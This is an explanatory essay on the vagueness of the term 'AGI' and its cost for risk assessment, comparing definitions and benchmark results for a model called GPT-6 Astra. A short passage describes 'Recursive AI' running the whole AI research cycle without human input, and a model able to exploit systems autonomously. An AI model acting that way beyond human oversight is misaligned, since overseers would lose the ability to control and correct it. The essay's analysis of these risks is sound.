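# The Vagueness of "AGI" and What It Costs Risk Assessment Across Disciplines

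## What is AGI, and why does its definition matter for judging risk?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence with abilities roughly as broad as a person's, unlike programs that do a single job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Researchers and companies have used the term for more than twenty years without agreeing on what a machine must do to qualify. In September 2026, two of the industry's best-known executives announced that AGI had arrived.

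The first was Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI. On 3 September, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman ended the press briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era" (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He was giving a personal opinion. OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI (Horne 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*), and Brockman left readers to decide whether it qualifies (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). In an account of the same briefing reproduced in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had such a clause) and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

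Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Huang has an obvious interest in the matter: *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. It was his second such announcement of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* recounts that he made the first in March because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had become popular. In August, between the two announcements, he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI was already here for certain tasks.

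Neither man named a definition, a test or a level of evidence. The AGI Society, a research association linked to a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed this out a week after the release in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and added that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Anyone checking the two claims therefore had to choose a standard first, and could reach a different verdict with a different one. The announcements also gave risk assessors no indication of which harms had become more likely.

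### From a research banner to a company mission

The older term, "artificial intelligence", goes back to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the founders of the field hoped for machines with the whole range of human intelligence, but by about 2000 people were using it for spam filters. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that a group of researchers set out in 2001 to write a book about the original ambition. They considered the titles "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence" but were satisfied with neither. Shane Legg, who would later co-found DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" on the group's mailing list. The group settled on the name in 2002, and a series of workshops starting in 2006 also used it.

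The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud on automated arms production and the risks of new technology. Hardly anyone noticed until around 2005, when Gubrud said in one of the AGI community's online discussions that the phrase was his. The people who spread the term had aims other than warning of danger. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the coinage to the mid-20th century, but that date fits "artificial intelligence" much better.

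The group wanted to break with the research of its day. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term became popular among researchers who disliked the turn towards single tasks, exemplified by the chess computer Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative because it divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, and she notes that many of the "narrow" projects later helped to advance machine intelligence. Ben Goertzel, an AGI pioneer, instead recalls scorn for the general approach, saying in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that in the 1990s, anyone who talked of building real thinking machines looked like "a nutcase".

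The meaning of AGI then narrowed as more people began to use the term. At first it implied a machine that could do anything a person can, including physical work such as making coffee or repairing a car. Science News describes how, as robotics fell behind the rest of computing, most of the field limited the definition to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to those that are "economically valuable". OpenAI wrote a version of this last definition into its charter. The Chinese company DeepSeek also has AGI as its main goal. Some governments refer to AGI in their strategies, and Musser writes that the term has steered trillions of dollars in investment. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, published in March 2024, Mitchell (2024) warned that large companies and entire governments were making important decisions based on what they thought AGI would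 entail, while AI researchers still argued over whether the term meant anything coherent.

### How "general" became mixed with "superhuman"

Breadth and level are separate properties, so a machine can be superhuman without being general, or the reverse. Musser gives an example of each. A pocket calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, the type of program behind today's chatbots, would attempt almost any request put into words but wrote poorly.

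Early AGI researchers expected machines to pass the human level sooner or later and saw nothing special about that level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point". They used a second term, artificial superintelligence (ASI), for what would come afterwards. People outside their circle gradually stopped making the distinction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says that many people who now speak of AGI really mean ASI, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. He defines AGI by breadth alone, and on that basis he and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, since language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, does not consider today's models even general. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than they do from far less text.

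How skilled a system is and how many kinds of task it can do bring different dangers. A specialist in biological weapons has reason to fear a system that surpasses every expert in one area of virology, even if it can do little else. An economist who studies unemployment would worry more about a moderately skilled system that can do most office tasks. If both are asked about "AGI", they can each answer carefully while having different systems in mind.

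### Four ways to disagree about one word

Environmental risk analysts faced this problem well before the current debate about AI. In 2002 Helen Regan, Mark Colyvan and Mark Burgman published a taxonomy of uncertainty, which Burgman (2009) builds on in *Kinds of uncertainty*, a chapter of his textbook on environmental risk. The main division is between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from poor instruments, scarce data, extrapolation and variation over time or space, and linguistic uncertainty, which comes from the words used. A forester can find out how many trees stand in a valley by counting them, but counting won't settle whether a valley with scattered trees is a "forest". Likewise, further test results for Astra reduce epistemic uncertainty about the model but not linguistic uncertainty.

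*Risk, assumptions and uncertainty* (Burgman, 2014) defines the main kinds of linguistic uncertainty. A word is ambiguous when it has two or more meanings and it is unclear which one the speaker intends, as with "bank" for a riverside or a place that keeps money. "AGI" is ambiguous even within OpenAI. The company's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Constantin gives the company's definition as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A tireless clerical system might meet the first definition but not the second. Ambiguity is the easiest kind to fix because a listener can ask which meaning the speaker intends, but listeners who assume they already know will not ask.

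Underspecification, which Burgman calls underspecificity, is unwanted generality. An underspecified statement has one meaning but lacks the details needed to act on it or test it. "Take this medicine regularly," for example, leaves out the dose and the hour. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed grading systems by level and placed ChatGPT among the "emerging" AGIs for matching or slightly beating an unskilled human at a wide range of nonphysical tasks. According to Scientific American, they did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish the human skill level for comparison. Burgman also lists context dependence, a failure to specify the context. For AGI, the missing context is often the same detail of which humans the machine has to match.

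A term may still be vague after the speaker has chosen a meaning and filled in the details. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with the word "tall", which has a single clear meaning although there is no specific height at which a person becomes tall. In an interview about Astra, reported in Chinese by 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, Brockman says that the model that crosses the line most people would draw for AGI may be the previous one, Astra or the next one. Even if he knew everything about the three models, he might be unable to pick one, because each is somewhat better than the last and the word "AGI" doesn't specify how good a model must be. An error of one model generation hardly matters to a historian, but it matters a good deal to a company with a legal duty that begins at AGI.

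Disagreements about values are easily mistaken for disagreements about language. Two parents may study the same exam results and pupil surveys and still disagree about which school is good, because one cares most about grades and the other about happy children. Definitions of AGI contain similar choices. Counting only "economically valuable" work leaves out much of what people do for one another without pay, and someone who thinks caring for a child is a central human ability will object however exact the wording is. In Scientific American, the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan makes a related point about human intelligence tests, which he sees as snapshots of current cultural values and conditions. His example is that high-school pupils who pass calculus today do what was out of reach a few hundred years ago, but are not necessarily cleverer than adults were then. A more precise definition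 cannot settle a dispute about values. At most, its drafters can be open about whose tasks they chose and why.

### Where the word enters a risk assessment

A risk assessment has four basic steps, whatever the subject. A town on a river, for example, names the hazard (a flood), describes the path to harm (water tops the embankment and reaches the hospital's generators), estimates how likely that is and how bad it would be, and decides which reading on the river gauge will start an evacuation. If the assessors put "AGI" where the town has its flood, the loose term causes trouble at every step:

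1. **Name the hazard.** One assessor may picture a system that replaces office workers and another a system that outwits every human being, so they start from different hazards under a single name.
2. **Describe the path to harm.** Each link in the path needs a particular ability and a particular kind of access, and the label "AGI" leaves open whether the system can break into a network, run a laboratory or only write text.
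3. **Estimate likelihood and severity.** A probability belongs to an event, so when two experts give 10% and 60% for "AGI by 2035" they may disagree about the future or may simply have different events in mind.
4. **Decide what triggers action.** A duty that begins "when AGI arrives" has no clear starting date unless someone has also fixed the test and the person who applies it.

Besides Brockman's remarks about AGI, the release of Astra came with an announcement that the model was OpenAI's first to reach the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own safety framework. According to Fried, this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Once OpenAI determined that Astra could reach this level, it slowed the release to add safety tests and restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group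 of trusted testers. The remarks about AGI were not tied to any such measure. Safety work can evidently be useful despite some vagueness. People can argue about what "well-protected" means, but the threshold refers to one ability and one path to harm, which was precise enough for OpenAI to act on.

Regulators have less freedom than a company that writes its own rules. Pei Wang, a computer scientist who took part in the discussions that produced the name AGI, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions is "simply impossible". Wang also said that the definition a government adopts could change which systems a law covers and who is responsible for what they do.

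The question is whether people from different fields can judge the risks of advanced AI together using a term this loose, and what they should use instead where they cannot. The looseness may do no harm. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says of current models in Science News that he does not think it matters "whether or not they're artificially generally intelligent"; they already have large effects, good and bad, without any consensus on the label. If he is right, assessors can study those effects directly without deciding whether the models are AGI. The looseness might even help. Goertzel and his colleagues built a research community around "AGI" with no accepted test for it, and sociologists of science use the term "boundary object" for something that lets groups work together without agreeing on what it means.

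## What do the competing definitions measure?

Mark Gubrud's original definition of AGI, from 1997, described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and are usable in almost any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind (quoted in Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, *Position: Levels of AGI*, 2023). This combines measures of how a machine works, what it can do and where people could use it. Later definitions usually focus on one of these, or on something else, such as how quickly the machine learns.

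Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, groups the definitions by "unit of achievement", meaning what each one counts. This is one author's grouping, but it is practical because two definitions can both mention the "human level" and still require different experiments. One researcher might count completed tasks while another measures how long a system takes to learn, even if both call the result AGI.

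### Reward across every computable environment

The most mathematical definition comes from Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared ten definitions by psychologists. What these had in common was an individual that interacts with its surroundings, can succeed or fail there, and has to adapt because the surroundings are not fully predictable. They summed this up as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

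To get from this phrase to a number, they model behaviour as an exchange of signals. At each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. One of their examples is a game with two coins. The player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess 1. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter think that seemingly any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern. The score of an agent π is then:

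Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a 5-bit program has a weight of 1/32 and one with a 15-bit program has a weight of 1/32,768, so a perfect result in the simpler environment adds 1,024 times as much to the score.

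Nobody can compute this sum exactly. It has infinitely many terms, and even a single K can't be computed in general. To prove that a 40-bit program is the shortest for some environment, a mathematician would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those keep running without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop.

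*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical test that approximates the measure by sampling environment programs at random from a simple computing language and averaging an agent's results. Agents that the experimenters expected to be more intelligent scored higher. The AGI Society also lists a test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which generates interactive environments automatically and works for agents of very different speeds.

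The main objection is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the programming language, or in theoretical terms on the "reference machine" that runs the program. Switching machines changes K by no more than a constant, which is harmless for many purposes but not for this one. Hutter himself later proved this with Jan Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which constructs a reference machine that gives great weight to a kind of trap. In the trap, an agent earns rewards normally as long as it follows one fixed policy, and gets zero forever after its first departure from it. With a suitable machine, any computable policy, however foolish, can score close to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed and that has the highest possible score on its own reference machine, scores close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure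 is "entirely subjective" unless someone finds a natural reference machine.

Defenders have two replies. The first is that the 2011 test used the first simple machine the experimenters tried, and the results stayed much the same after small modifications. This suggests that reasonable machines may roughly agree, though defenders admit it is a single data point. The second reply, from *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021), is that dependence on the choice of machine may be an advantage, because a researcher who wants to measure chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess-like environments have short programs. That may be useful, but it means giving up on a single universal score.

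*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds the objection that the weights make an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. The environments that matter to a risk assessor, such as a hospital or a power grid, would presumably need very long programs, so performance there would hardly affect the score.

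### How efficiently a system learns something new

Legg and Hutter also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child can do less but may pick up new things faster. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, after allowing for what it knew beforehand and how much experience it had. Two pupils who get the same mark in Spanish are not equally good learners if one has lived in Madrid for ten years and the other began studying it last month. On this view, a model that has trained on millions of worked examples shows little intelligence by solving one more of the same type.

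Chollet's ARC-AGI tests put the idea into practice with puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memory or brute force. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. After some systems beat the first version using large amounts of computing power, a harder second version replaced it. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the second version's private puzzles, according to Aguilera Briones. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the system in unfamiliar, interactive game-like environments without verbal instructions, and the system has to work out both the goal and how to reach it.

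The 2025 scores are out of date. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, evaluated GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. The AGI Society reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that passes the puzzle to the model and returns its moves) and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning between requests. On 96% of the levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person in ARC Prize's comparison group. The gap between the two scores comes from the software around the model, so anyone who quotes a score needs to state which set-up produced it.

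Critics object that the ARC-AGI tests may measure skill at one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. The usual reply is that the puzzles are diverse and people find them easy, so a machine that fails them must lack some real ability. That was a good reply while machines were failing, but it gives much less support for concluding that a machine that passes has general intelligence. ARC Prize itself warns that a top score on ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of AGI. Replacing the test whenever systems catch up also means that scores on different versions are not comparable.

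Some other definitions include learning but do not use its efficiency as the measure. Morris and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan, who defines AGI as AI that is not specialised for particular tasks but can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. They also cite Gary Marcus, whose definition requires flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. Marcus also proposed five concrete tests, including understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

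### Performance by breadth and level

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine definitions of AGI, including Shanahan's and Marcus's, before proposing a scale instead of a single threshold. The scale grades skill ("performance") and breadth ("generality") separately. They compare it to the levels of driving automation, which gave engineers and regulators common terms for how far a car can drive itself.

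| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
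| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None (this would be superintelligence) |

From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A system that writes English, for instance, is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system qualifies for a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so its results on the rest may be much better or worse. Morris and colleagues point out that the order in which a system gains skills may matter for safety, for example if it becomes strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning.

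"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale from ability. At the lowest level, a person does everything. Above that, the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and finally an agent that acts alone. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people still decide which one to use, so an extremely able system could work purely as a consultant. Separating the two scales is useful for risk assessment because the same model can be dangerous at one level of autonomy and fairly safe at another.

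Morris and colleagues rate a system by what it could do, even if no one has released it, because law, ethics or cost can keep a capable system out of use. A released system can also perform below its capability. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert based on the quality of its pictures, but it may be only competent in ordinary use because most people find it hard to write good prompts.

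The main weakness is still that the scale specifies neither the tasks nor the pass mark. Morris and colleagues expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, since people are not good at everything either. They defend leaving the tasks open by arguing that the choice is too complex and important for one group of researchers and needs people from many disciplines and organisations. They also describe a test that can already show that a system has *not* reached a level, by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. This limits exaggerated claims, but proving that a system has reached a level still requires the missing list of tasks.

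The scale also excludes physical tasks. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls this choice unexplained and says that it ranks the mental above the physical, although physical tasks are no harder to test. Morris and colleagues do give a reason, which is that robotics lags behind other abilities. This explains why requiring physical tasks would delay AGI, but not why physical skill should be irrelevant to general intelligence. They also acknowledge that physical skill makes a system more general.

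### A profile of mental abilities

Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks an AGI should be tested on. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from the tests of human thinking that psychologists have designed over more than a century. It defines AGI as a system able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the sceptic Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, an authority on the psychological theory it uses.

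That theory, called Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC), grew out of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test results tend to rise and fall together. It arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One of McGrew's lists has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and made ten machine domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10% of the "AGI score", and 100% means AGI.

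The tasks range from trivial to fairly hard. A grader may ask what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, or how to get out of a maze in a picture. One question, about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place, tests whether the system invents facts. There is no official set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the task descriptions and whatever good tests exist at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different totals.

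They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
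| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These figures describe old models and do not show how GPT-6 Astra or its competitors would perform. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still lists only the original two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, also relies on the 2025 scores.

The jagged profile, a pattern of great strength in some areas and weakness in others, has lasted better. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which engineers use one of a model's strengths to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories can reread a huge amount of text at every request, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. They consider such workarounds brittle. A user may care only that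 the job gets done, which is one reason a cognitive test and a job test can give different results.

Critics have mostly objected to the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system with 90% in speed earns 9 points even if it retains nothing from one session to the next, and doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. Reynolds also objects that the method tests a system only once. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the use of an ordinary average, which lets a high score in one domain hide a zero in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores instead of adding them, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scores zero in memory.

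Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are one of many reasonable choices and that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. Assessors should follow that advice because only the profile shows which abilities are missing.

A deeper objection is that a test made for people may measure something else in a machine. A person who can repeat a long string of digits probably has a good memory in daily life too, because human abilities tend to go together. We cannot assume the same of software, and Aguilera Briones lists this among the method's open questions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that the human tests are disputed. Critics have accused them of bias against disabled people and ethnic minorities, and factor analysis cannot prove that a single underlying ability causes the correlations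 between test scores. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions so that a model cannot rely on memorised answers, but this does not establish that a correct answer means the same in a machine as in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that their examples are in English and tied to particular cultures.

### Paid work

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, a system is AGI if it is "highly autonomous" and does most economically valuable work better than people. Measuring machines by jobs is an older idea. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an "employment test", proposed by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson in 2005, that tracks progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" measures economic success by a single figure, requiring an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

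The economic definition does not always require independence. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. They describe their definition as similar to the one in OpenAI's charter, but they leave out "highly autonomous" and say they want to emphasise measurable performance over the independent pursuit of goals. A system that does excellent work under constant direction could therefore count as AGI under RAND's definition but not under OpenAI's.

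Surveys of AI researchers use two stricter outcomes. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Forecasters predict when each will happen, but neither has a test attached. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question is about occupations becoming automatable, and its instructions tell respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. For example, machines might be able to do every job in a country where law or custom keeps people in many of them.

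Measuring any of these outcomes requires many decisions that the short definitions leave open. In the charter, "most" work could mean most occupations, most working hours or most wages. The charter also leaves open the quality standard, the amount of supervision and the price at which a machine counts as outperforming a worker. The choice of industries is disputed too. In November 2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of tests in 11 fields including chip design, law, biology and software engineering, on which the best model scored 12%. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue against weighting such a test by each industry's share of the economy, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. They deliberately omit government, real estate and insurance. This is sensible for tracking where AI companies will earn money, but an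 official estimating how many people could lose their jobs needs a test that covers the omitted industries.

The best-known objection to the economic definitions is that they neglect unpaid work. Morris and colleagues offer the partial reply that artistic creativity can produce books that sell, and emotional intelligence may help someone run a company. Hendrycks and colleagues object that economic value can also come without general intelligence, as with the iPhone, a narrow technology that brings in billions. Both objections are sound if the aim is to measure a mind. Aguilera Briones gives the strongest defence of the economic approach, arguing that the arrival of AGI matters because of its effect on work, so a definition tied to work measures what society cares about. Such a definition is a poor guide to biological risk, though, because the ability to help with a pathogen may make up a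 tiny share of paid work.

### A change on the scale of the industrial revolution

"Transformative AI" is defined by AI's effects on the world rather than by a machine's abilities. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the term its usual meaning in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. It has been popular with forecasters and funders, who want to plan for large consequences without first settling what intelligence is. The definition does not require a general system, since many specialised programs could be transformative together. A highly capable general system kept in a laboratory would not meet the definition if nothing outside changed.

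There is no agreed way to measure such a transition. Obvious candidates include the growth rate of the world economy, employment, life expectancy and the distribution of power between states. But the evidence comes late. Historians still disagree about when the industrial revolution began, despite having two centuries of records. Even if growth clearly jumped, people could still disagree about how much of the jump was due to AI and how much to cheap energy or a new trade policy.

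This makes the term a poor warning, because a safety rule that started only after society had changed on that scale would start too late. Its supporters can reply that they use it to choose which futures to prepare for, not to certify a particular model. Sarma and colleagues separate three targets of forecasts: technical capability, operational deployment and societal transformation. If analysts keep these separate, "transformative AI" is a reasonable name for the third. Confusion arises when a forecast of societal transformation appears in a discussion of what a model can do in the laboratory, since years of investment, regulation and public resistance may lie between the two.

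### Automation of AI research

A narrower approach looks only at the ability to develop AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system "Recursive AI" if it can "independently conduct the entire AI R&D lifecycle" and so create much more advanced systems without human input. They list it separately from AGI and say that some strategically important types of AI can arrive before or after AGI. A system might be very good at designing and training models but very bad at comforting a patient or understanding a film. They also distinguish Recursive AI from "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

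Hendrycks and colleagues single out this work because it can create a feedback loop. If an AI system can build a better one, that one can build the next, and progress no longer has to wait for human researchers. They think this could lead to superintelligence. Their definition is demanding because "entire" includes choosing the research questions, running the experiments and judging the results. An AI that writes nearly all the code while people choose the questions and judge the results would not meet it.

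Since automation will probably come in stages, some analysts prefer to track a percentage. Sarma and colleagues suggest several signals that should make decision-makers revise an expectation of slow progress, including AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. This threshold is ambiguous in the same way as "most" work in OpenAI's definition. Half of the lines of code, half of the researchers' hours and half of the important ideas are very different amounts of automation, and a company could pass 50% on one measure long before the others. External tests can help a little. GDPx, for instance, includes recursive self-improvement among its 11 fields, but a good result there shows what a model can do on set problems, not how a laboratory is using it.

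Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. The companies hold the records that would settle the question, and may not want competitors or regulators to see them. Sarma and colleagues call this a collective action problem and propose that laboratories agree on standard measurements, through voluntary commitments or with help from governments. Without such measurements, outsiders have to guess from indirect signs, which the RAND report describes as far less reliable. Still, the quantity is more concrete than "general intelligence", and laboratories could start recording it before anyone agreed on whether their models were AGI.

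| Definition | Unit measured | Comparison group | Is deployment required? | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Expected reward over all computable environments, weighted towards simple ones | None; the scale is absolute | No | Only by approximation, and the result depends on the reference machine |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Skill gained on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience | Ordinary people facing the same puzzles | No | Yes for ARC-AGI scores, if the tester reports the harness |
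| Levels of AGI | Percentile reached on most non-physical tasks | Adults with the relevant skill; unskilled people at level 1 | No | Not fully, until someone fixes the tasks and the pass mark |
| CHC profile | Scores in ten mental domains | A well-educated adult | No | Yes, by hand, though graders may differ |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans doing that work | Disputed | Partly, after agreement on the work, the quality and what "most" means |
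| HLMI | Every task, done better and more cheaply without help | Human workers | No | One failed task can refute a claim; confirming it would take a vast number of tests |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, done better and more cheaply | Human workers | Not in the survey's wording, though Sarma and colleagues describe it so | As for HLMI, with whole occupations in place of tasks |
| Transformative AI | Size of the change in society | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Yes | Yes, but late and with disputes about the cause |
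| Automation of AI research | Share of AI development that needs no human input | Human AI researchers | Not for the ability; yes for the share actually automated | Hardly, without access to company records |

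## Why can the same system count as AGI under one definition and not another?

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that GPT-6 Astra meets the definition of AGI that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier, at the first of its four stages. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, calls the same model a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but adds "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The two do not seem to disagree about what Astra did. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of puzzles can only sample that ability.

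### GPT-6 Astra against the proposed tests

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared the public evidence on it with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Some of these tests had direct results. ARC Prize had run ARC-AGI-3 itself, and OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

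For other tests, including Alan Turing's Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the Society found evidence only from earlier GPT models. In the Imitation Game, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. Newer models will probably do at least as well, but this is an inference from the earlier models' results.

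Astra was not directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of intelligence. The proposals include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, but none of the scores in the Society's summary of the evidence comes from a robot or from a job held for months.

People can also easily credit one system with another's work. Within days of the two executives' announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society treats the proposed solution as relevant to what OpenAI can build, but not as proof of what Astra can do.

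Even a full set of results would not settle whether a system is AGI, because someone would still have to decide which humans to compare it with, which tasks to count, which set-up to allow, how to combine the scores and how reliably the system must succeed. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, thinks there will probably never be a single test, because of the word "general".

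### The choices behind a verdict

Whether a system matches human performance depends on which humans it is compared with. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and paid them $115 per 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Because this excludes people who did not finish the level, it is a stricter standard than the median of all participants. Astra beat this baseline on 96% of levels.

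Employers instead compare a model with a trained employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, including Astra's successor GPT-6.2 Astra. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. A model can therefore be more efficient than a typical member of the public at an unfamiliar game and still do worse than a trained person at that person's job.

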